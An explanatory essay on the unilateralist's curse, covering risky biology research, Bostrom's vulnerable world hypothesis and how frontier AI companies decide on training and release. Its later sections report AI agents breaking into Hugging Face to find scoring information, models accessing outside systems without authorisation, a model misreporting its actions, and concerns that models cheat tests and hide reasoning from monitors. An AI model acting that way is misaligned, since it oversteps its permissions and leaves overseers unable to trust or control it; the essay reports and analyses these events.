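Rational caution helps, but voting is much better because it uses everyone's information. Majority voting is an example of a third kind of remedy, in which people defer to a law, an institution or the group. American microbiologists deferred in this way in 1974, when they agreed to stop certain experiments on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, settled on safety guidelines in February 1975.

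Deferring to national laws can recreate the unilateralist's curse between countries, since the work can move to whichever country judges it most favourably. Who votes also matters, because people who think a technology is a bad idea rarely learn how to use it. A vote among those able to use it will therefore probably favour going ahead.

### When the lone dissenter is right

Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most of the officials who could have leaked them presumably thought it wrong. *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the argument by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), admits that the principle could also be read as requiring Galileo to obey the Catholic Church and stop promoting the idea that the Earth orbits the Sun. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds the examples of Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors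 to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery. It argues that people already defer too much, and that anyone who wants to stop an action should point to a specific harm.

Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones. They also suggest that acting alone may have done good in the past by offsetting a strong pressure to conform, which has since weakened in science. Or humanity may have been lucky that innovation, in effect one large gamble, turned out well. In Ellsberg's case, a vote that included the public might have supported him.

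The possible harm differs between these cases. If Galileo had been wrong, other astronomers could easily have corrected him, but nobody can recall a virus once it is spreading. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, makes a related point that a chemist developing drugs can safely pass along a doubtful molecule because later trials can catch its side effects. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, new technologies and poorly regulated fields, where such safeguards are missing. A general rule of conformity would be too broad, but it is reasonable to ask for other people's agreement before doing something that could cause large-scale, irreversible harm.

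### The bird-flu studies

In 2011 two research groups altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in Wisconsin. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. The researchers wanted to know whether the virus could cause a pandemic, and hoped health officials could use the results to watch for dangerous mutations in naturally occurring viruses. Critics feared a laboratory accident or misuse of the published work.

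The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had paid for both studies, but outside reviewers assessed their security risks only after the experiments were finished. In December 2011 a government advisory board, which had no power to enforce its advice, asked the journals Science and Nature to leave out the details. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in such work, which they extended to about a year. In March, after seeing revised papers, the board reversed its advice, voting unanimously in favor of Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 in favor of Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared by the end of June.

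Scientists did hold back together during the pause, but those who wanted to continue decided when to end it. Armstrong similarly objects that the researchers relied on reviewers with priorities close to their own and on safety procedures not designed for rare catastrophes.

In October 2014, after accidents at government laboratories, the United States stopped new funding for research that might make flu and two other respiratory viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and set up a review panel, which later let both groups resume. In May 2025 President Donald Trump suspended federal funding again and ordered a new policy within 120 days. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised the NIH on the drafts, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason to miss the deadline. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) appeared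 on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

The policy bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful in any of several listed ways and could have serious consequences for society. An independent body must review projects that might fall into this category. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance. The 2025 suspension stays in force until they have issued it and the reviews are working.

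Researchers still make the first judgement about their own projects. They must certify in writing whether a proposal could be dangerous, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the proposals they declare harmless. This leaves the most optimistic researchers some room to decide for themselves, though those who fail to report dangerous work can lose up to five years of federal funding. Privately funded laboratories face no ban, and extending one to them would require a new law.

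The American Society for Microbiology thinks the definitions are too broad and will hamper the response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, says in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should pay for safer facilities and training instead. Better facilities would reduce accidents but not the misuse of published results.

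### Horsepox and the sale of DNA

In January 2018 the journal PLOS ONE published a paper by David Evans and colleagues at the University of Alberta, who had recreated horsepox, a virus that may no longer exist in nature, using DNA they ordered from a company. Horsepox is not known to threaten people, but it is related to the smallpox virus, which officially survives in only two laboratories. Tonix, the company that paid for the research, hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics answered that good vaccines already existed and that the paper made it easier to bring smallpox back.

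WHO rules limited who could hold smallpox DNA but did not cover horsepox. Two leading journals rejected the paper before PLOS ONE's review committee decided that its benefits outweighed its risks, so one favourable decision was enough to get the work published, just as one had been enough to get it done. Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher, suggested in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that February that this was a case of the unilateralist's curse. Evans defended the work by saying that experts already knew such a synthesis was possible, since another group had made poliovirus from scratch in 2002. If so, the paper did less harm than its critics feared, but a published demonstration can still help non-experts.

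The company that sells the DNA can refuse an order. Many suppliers have voluntarily checked orders and customers for years, but a buyer can avoid these checks by finding one supplier that does not make them. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a White House policy, issued on 5 November 2026, that tries to close this gap. From October 2027, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious requests and screen orders with software that a government agency has tested. The policy also requires machines that make DNA inside a laboratory to refuse jobs that the screening has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

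Private buyers can still use suppliers that skip the checks. NTI notes that responsible companies have had to compete with such suppliers, and that major American suppliers now support a law covering every company. Bills in both chambers of Congress would do this. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects foreign suppliers to adopt American standards without a treaty if they need them to sell in the United States. Trade restrictions worked in a similar way to protect the ozone layer. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are pursuing their own rules.

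None of this would clearly have stopped the horsepox project. The July policy bars federal money for recreating extinct viruses, but Evans worked in Canada with private funding. A certified supplier might have questioned the order, but a university team with a medical purpose would probably have satisfied it. Screening is better at stopping a malicious buyer than a respectable scientist with poor judgement.

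### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Living things build proteins almost entirely from one form and DNA from the other. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognise molecules partly by shape, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses and other predators that limit the numbers of ordinary bacteria might not be able to attack it.

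In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create a mirror organism without convincing evidence that it would be safe, and they published a 299-page technical report with the warning. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of them had regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal until their own analysis changed their minds. They thought the capability was at least ten years away.

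The warning is partly speculative because nobody has observed a mirror bacterium. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reported one immunologist's complaint that the analysis paid too little attention to possible immune responses and to the many drugs available. A mirror bacterium would also find fewer usable nutrients. These doubts affect how likely a disaster seems, but they are a weak reason to make the organism, because its expected benefits are small and researchers can study useful mirror molecules without it.

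Restraint is unusually easy with mirror bacteria because no laboratory would have to abandon a finished project and no government would have to give up a weapon. Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts them with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage. It reports that leading scientists in China, the United States and Europe now agree that no one should create mirror bacteria.

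So far there are more recommendations than rules. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that a 2025 conference held in the spirit of Asilomar endorsed the scientists' position, and that a UNESCO bioethics committee proposed a global moratorium. Britain's main public research funder has added mirror biology to its guidance on work with potential for misuse. The American policy of July 2026 goes further, since its funding ban covers the creation of mirror organisms. None of these measures binds a privately funded laboratory in another country. BBC Science Focus reports that the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to make such an organism is growing. If making one becomes much easier, the agreement of most scientists will matter less, because the most optimistic scientist will again be able to go ahead without the others.

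### Aum Shinrikyo and the Rees–Pinker bet

Evans, Fouchier and Kawaoka wanted to help people, but Martin Rees's warning about village idiots with global range also covered people who intend harm. The best-known test case is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement whose leaders, headed by Shoko Asahara, wanted to cause mass death. In the early 1990s Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan, assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars and some trained scientists.

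Aum worked on anthrax and botulinum toxin for several years and tried repeatedly to use them, but these attempts are not known to have killed anyone. In 1993 members released anthrax from a building in Tokyo, but scientists later found that the bacteria were a harmless vaccine strain. Aum did much more damage with the nerve gas sarin, killing 13 people on the Tokyo underground in March 1995 and injuring thousands.

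Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed former Aum members in prison, found that the group's leader, Asahara, had often valued loyalty above competence. To succeed, many people would have had to work well together in secret for years, under a leader who did not welcome bad news. The same features that made Aum malevolent therefore made it incompetent. But it survived long enough to learn from some of its failures, partly because the police were reluctant to investigate a religious organisation. The police had strong reasons to investigate, since members had murdered a lawyer and his family in 1989.

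Aum is only one case, and a skilled insider would not face the same obstacles. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an American army laboratory, acting alone, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins killed himself before any trial, and a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence by itself did not prove the case. Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so neither attack shows what would happen with a contagious disease.

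A pandemic that killed many millions would still be far from human extinction. Toby Ord's personal estimate is a 1 in 30 chance that engineered pandemics will cause an existential catastrophe this century. *Exaggerating the risks* questions his argument, noting that the fossil record contains only one confirmed case of disease wiping out a mammal species, a rat on Christmas Island. This is good evidence about natural diseases but weaker for engineered ones.

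In 2017 Rees bet the psychologist Steven Pinker that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. The stake was $400, according to UnHerd. Covid-19 caused enough casualties in time, so the result depended on whether the virus came from a laboratory accident or from animals. Rees (2021), in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, asked whether it was time to name a winner, but the bet remained unsettled that year. The science writer Matt Ridley predicted in The Spectator's *Wuhan wager* that Rees would probably have to pay, but thought this would be the wrong result.

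The origin of Covid-19 remains disputed. A WHO advisory group said in June 2025 that most of the available evidence suggested the virus came from animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory accident. Even a clear answer would be little guide to the future, since Rees could lose the bet and still be right about the next thirty years. The dispute shows how hard it can be to establish whether a biological disaster resulted from an error. Governments that cannot agree on what happened will find it hard to punish anyone or to learn from it.

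### What AI assistance changes

AI models could give unskilled people the knowledge of experts, which would weaken the obstacle that defeated Aum. In April 2025 the research group SecureBio and its collaborators reported that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions about practical laboratory problems. A month later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons.

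Answering questions is easier than working in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025 the research organisation Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt harmless laboratory tasks. Some of the novices could use AI models, and the rest had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. SecureBio and the research institute RAND later examined the participants' conversations with the models and found, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, that the models often gave incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only thing holding the novices back.

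This is reassuring about the models of mid-2025 but much less so about later ones, because models have improved greatly since then and developers are working to stop them giving wrong advice. The trial also tested beginners, and AI may help trained biologists more because they can recognise bad answers.

In terms of the unilateralist's curse, AI assistance raises N, the number of people who can act. It may also give AI companies a chance to refuse, since they can train their models not to help and can monitor what users ask. This protection depends on every capable model having it, but users can remove the safeguards from models they can download.

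Governments have done little about this so far. The American policy of July 2026 does not prohibit purely computational research, even the design of new biological agents, unless it involves a country or organisation the government considers a security concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will set up a group to follow developments. DNA screening may be more useful, because someone who designs a dangerous agent on a computer still needs physical material to make it. But the screening software must also recognise sequences designed by AI, which may not resemble any known pathogen.

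### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom considers what would happen if mass destruction became easy. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. He asks readers to imagine that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb at home from common materials. Physicists in the 1930s could not have known that this was impossible.

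Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, some discovery will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments cannot reliably prevent small groups from committing serious crimes, the world has no effective way to solve global collective-action problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would use a destructive technology even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population or an equally severe economic collapse, so it need not be an existential catastrophe.

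A rough calculation shows that prevention would have to be almost perfect. Suppose one person in ten million, or about 800 people worldwide, would use such a technology. If the police had a 99% chance of stopping each of them, about eight would still succeed. To keep the chance of even one success below 1%, the police would need about a 99.999% chance of stopping each person.

Bostrom doubts that governments could block every dangerous line of research or change everyone's motives. He therefore considers preventive policing strong enough to intercept almost any individual, and global governance that could make every country take part, since a country that failed to police its own territory would endanger the rest. His extreme example is a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI systems alert human officers to suspicious behaviour. He argues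 that such policing and governance would be needed if the hypothesis is true. He thinks it may be wise to develop the capacity for them before anyone makes the dangerous discovery, but he does not recommend building the panopticon now.

A reckless or malevolent ruler who controlled the system could identify every opponent before they organised, and a world government would have no foreign rivals to weaken it or shelter dissidents. If such a regime lasted indefinitely, it could be an existential catastrophe. The economist Bryan Caplan guessed in 2008 that a totalitarian world government had a 5% chance of arising in the next thousand years and lasting at least a thousand more. Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could lead to tyranny, and suggests protections such as independent oversight and software that hides people's identities, but a government that controlled the surveillance could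 probably remove both.

The choice also depends on whether a black ball exists, which nobody knows. If one does, waiting for proof could be fatal, but if none does, the world would have accepted a serious risk of permanent tyranny for nothing. The evidence from biology favours narrower measures for now. Ordinary detectives could have stopped Aum by following up the crimes it had already committed. Checks on DNA orders and outside review of a few kinds of experiment reach the people most able to do harm, without surveillance of everyone else.

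## Advanced AI: decisions inside a few companies

Many laboratories can alter a virus, but only a few companies can train the most capable AI models, because the computers cost billions of dollars. These frontier developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and several companies in China. Some of their leaders worry that a model might pursue goals nobody intended and escape human control. No American law requires these companies to get permission before building a model.

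### Who decides

A company has to decide whether to train a new model, whether to use it internally and whether to release it. The danger can start before release, although public debate concentrates on that decision. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding and generating data and which it had no plans to sell (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising*, 2026). Such a model can do damage if it gets out of a test environment, and it can help build its successor before outsiders know it exists.

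The chief executive normally makes these decisions with a few senior colleagues. A board of directors can dismiss the chief executive, investors can withhold money, and staff can object or leave. The strength of these checks varies by company. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so the board cannot remove him against his will. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described in 2023 how Anthropic's founders had agreed to hand control of their board to outside experts with little financial interest in the company's success. But under the terms Anthropic published that year, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the experts' powers without the experts' consent. *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarises a critic's view that the arrangement is weak and open to investors' influence.

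### OpenAI's board crisis

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take investors' money, but the non-profit's board kept control, and the board's duty was to benefit humanity rather than to make a profit. The board could dismiss the chief executive without anyone else's approval.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave no examples. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Many of them had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had voted for the dismissal,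 also signed the letter. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

The OpenAI board's firing of Sam Altman in 2023 is an imperfect test of whether a board could stop a dangerous model. A review by the law firm WilmerHale concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a loss of trust, not concern about safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the departing directors, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety procedures. On either account, the directors clearly had the power to fire him, but they had to reverse the decision because they could not make the staff or Microsoft work with a replacement. They might have done better if they had explained their reasons, and a board worried about a particular model might have stronger evidence to show. But it would also face employees and investors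 with much more to lose than in 2023.

When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of a new for-profit company and the right to appoint and remove its directors. Microsoft received about 27%. The Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model, which is a more precise power than dismissing the chief executive. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained a commitment that directors would put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests on safety questions. But at first nearly the same people sat on both boards, so the Foundation had little independence from the company.

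Investors' influence is likely to grow. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after a sale that valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. OpenAI expects to list its shares in 2027. Customers also press for fewer restrictions. Anthropic updated its models in September partly in response to complaints that they refused too many requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

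### A race between rational teams

Competition could lead to disaster even if every company had a sensible chief executive. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, showed this with a simple model. In it, n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

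A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all of them choose the same safety level. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, two things change:

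- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the expected gain is εse/µ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the disaster risk is now higher by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

s = µ/(en),

or at s = 1 if this formula gives more than 1. Safety falls as the number of teams or their enmity rises. It increases with µ, because when capability varies a lot, skimping on precautions is less likely to change who wins.

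If the teams instead know each other's capabilities, the most capable team takes just enough risk that the runner-up would not gain by taking more to overtake it. If its lead is Δ, it chooses safety s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.2, its safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. The table shows the average risk when µ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if everyone knows every team's capability |
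|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

The race makes the teams in this model worse off even though they understand the risks perfectly. With two teams, full enmity and no information, the formula in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives each team an expected payoff of 0.25. Each would get 0.5 if both took every precaution.

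The percentages come from a simplified model and are not forecasts. Each team chooses its safety level once, so nobody can respond to a rival's caution or learn from a small accident. Only the first AI matters, and there are no regulators, customers or courts. The model also assumes that safety always slows a team down, although some safety work makes a product more reliable and easier to sell. A reckless team could make the outcome worse than the table shows, since it would underestimate the disaster risk that restrains the others.

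The finding about information is awkward for people who want companies to disclose more about their models, but Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach an agreement. The effect of disclosure also depends on what companies share. Knowing that a rival is close behind encourages a company to hurry. But in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), companies slow down when they immediately publish all their capability research, because none of them can gain a lead by hurrying. Real companies would keep some of their research private, and what they published would also reach foreign rivals.

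Gan also estimates how much a common speed limit would achieve. The estimate takes two assumptions from another group's scenario: that three racing companies would take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and that the chance of catastrophe would be 75%. If so, the common limit that would serve the companies best would extend the 18 months to 69 and reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. Slowing down helps because it gives safety researchers more time to learn before the most dangerous stage. If only one company slows down, the benefit is much smaller, since its rivals slow only part of the way.

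Some experimental evidence suggests that competition encourages risk-taking. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their choices partly on what their opponent had done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. The participants were playing a game, but companies that trail their rivals face a similar temptation.

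### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise.

Anthropic (2026) said that it could not tell clearly from its tests when a model had become dangerous. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. Anthropic also said that politicians had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and that one company might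 be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. It cited RAND, which had concluded that security against the most capable hackers was "currently not possible".

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It sets nonbinding public goals. The company must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

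Uncertainty about the tests is a weak argument for dropping the promise, because a company that cannot tell whether a model is dangerous has reason to be more careful. The argument from competition is stronger. Anthropic wrote that if one company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). This resembles the unilateralist's curse, except that the other companies may be acting from self-interest and not just optimism. Anthropic could also change its promise without outside approval, which shows how weak a voluntary promise is.

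A dispute with the Defense Department soon gave Anthropic's argument some support. The department cut its use of Claude, Anthropic's model, after the company refused some military uses on safety grounds. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026).

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of AI agents, models that can carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had told them to. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been looking mainly for information about how OpenAI would score the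 test.

Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, November). Whether OpenAI was mistaken or reckless depends on whether it had good reason to doubt those safeguards beforehand.

Other companies have had similar problems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* says Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models accessed outside systems without authorisation, and Meta has disclosed one incident. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Several of these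 incidents happened during testing, so a rule that applied only at a model's release would have come too late.

### Decisions to hold back

In August, OpenAI delayed its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had dangerous hacking abilities. That month, Anthropic said it did not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described this as surprising because Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two. In September, OpenAI decided to release Astra broadly but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

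On 28 September OpenAI said that it had shelved its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version of its model. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreporting what it had done, and that it went beyond what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

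This is the clearest recent example of an internal check working, because OpenAI gave up a planned product when no law or outside order required it to. Jain also said that the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users, which suggests a lower bar for models it uses only internally. The delay was short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had by then called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and that a more capable group of agents could do far more damage than the one that attacked Hugging Face. He promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's so that they could check whether Anthropic followed its own safety practices. *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet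 'swarm' threat* (Devor) reports that Altman agreed companies should slow down but worried that competitors would not cooperate.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment (how reliably it follows its developers' intentions). Anthropic also paused new frontier releases until it could detect misuse better. It now waits 14 days before letting a newly trained frontier model help with research on future models, except for safety work. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports these details and quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

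### Staff and outside critics

Employees who might have to build these models are one of the few groups that can slow a company from inside. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, resigned publicly in September and called for a pause. On 24 November Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* describes two of their concerns: that rewarding models for passing tests during training can teach them to cheat, and that the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Some employees wanted training to stop, while others thought the problems could be fixed.

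Anonymous staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have warned about unreleased models, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The staff may not have been typical of their colleagues, but their warnings are more credible because they knew about models that outsiders could not examine and had a financial interest in their employers' success.

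In a statement published on 18 November, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win trust while racing to build AI that could improve itself. It also criticised the end of the pause commitment and alleged that Anthropic had tried to weaken safety bills in California and New York. The statement's signatories included Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of the rival company xAI, and the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow. Some signatories want AI to develop faster and others want it to slow down, so they presumably disagree about what Anthropic should do instead.

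Mint's report of the statement does not include a reply from Anthropic. Amodei had answered similar criticisms in October, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei pointed to Anthropic's support for California's safety law, its delay in releasing the Mythos model, its dispute with the Defense Department and its refusal to sell to Chinese companies. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were costly but thinks Anthropic had little choice in several of them. Amodei's examples are good evidence that the company will sometimes give up money for safety, but they do not address the complaint that it gave up a commitment designed for the most dangerous situations.

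### What the state laws can stop

Three states have passed laws aimed at frontier developers. The table draws on 2026 summaries by The Paypers and the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| Law | Takes effect | Main requirements for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
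| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar to the other two, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

Suppose a chief executive decides to train or use a model that the company's safety staff consider too dangerous. Under SB 53, the staff can report a catastrophic danger to the authorities without losing their jobs, and the company must give the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The company can also face a penalty for breaking its safety framework, but it writes that framework itself and can change it if it publishes the new version and explains why. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company at the rule's $500 million threshold. The New York law also caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million.

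None of these laws lets an official block a model. An earlier version of the New York bill would have prohibited companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped that ban. The Illinois auditors will be able to report that a company is ignoring its own framework, which is harder to dismiss than an employee's complaint, but they cannot order it to stop.

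Disclosure may still influence a company that has customers, shareholders and staff to lose. It works badly against a determined chief executive, and the company can choose how much to promise. Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with SB 53 separately from its main safety policy. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he relays a complaint from another critic, Nathan Calvin, that the SB 53 framework has no binding rules about internal use.

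A lawsuit can have more effect than a small fine, but usually only after something has gone wrong. California's case against OpenAI might encourage companies to be careful by showing that they can be liable for what their agents do. The threat of liability would be little help against a catastrophe that left no court to award damages or caused more damage than any company could pay for.

The federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the process. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no penalties. Gan points out that it also sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI,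 so each company still gains as much as before by speeding up.

Anthropic has proposed a stronger law. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes an Anthropic official saying that the Commerce Department should be able to ask a federal court to block a dangerous model that lacks adequate safeguards. This would be a real outside check, although a court case might be too slow to stop internal use. Mowshowitz objects that the draft would also have overridden parts of the state laws. Amodei has since said that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas. He also wants Congress to require a 60-to-90-day wait before a powerful new model can help build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

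### Recklessness or competition?

The case that AI executives are reckless starts with their own warnings. Amodei writes that building AI too fast is reckless, and he thinks a group of agents might be able to take over the internet within a year, yet his company keeps building more capable models. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei's company is winning the race and that the industry should not be allowed to regulate itself. Executives also have a large financial interest in believing they can manage the danger. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, says that talk of existential risk distracts from harms AI already causes, such as its use in war.

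Executives' usual defence is that stopping alone would achieve little. A researcher quoted by Fortune (2026) said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. The race models partly support this defence, since the companies in them cut safety or hurry without misjudging the risk. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is the best choice whatever others do. It argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race and that supporters of racing overestimate the benefits of winning.

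The events of 2026 suggest that competition limits executives' choices but still leaves them some. OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic delayed training it would otherwise have started in November. Neither seems to have lost its place among the leaders. But the delays lasted only weeks or months, and Google released four new models between mid-October and 18 November. A more careful chief executive could probably slow one company somewhat, and a more reckless one could do a good deal of harm by skipping tests or making rivals feel they had to follow.

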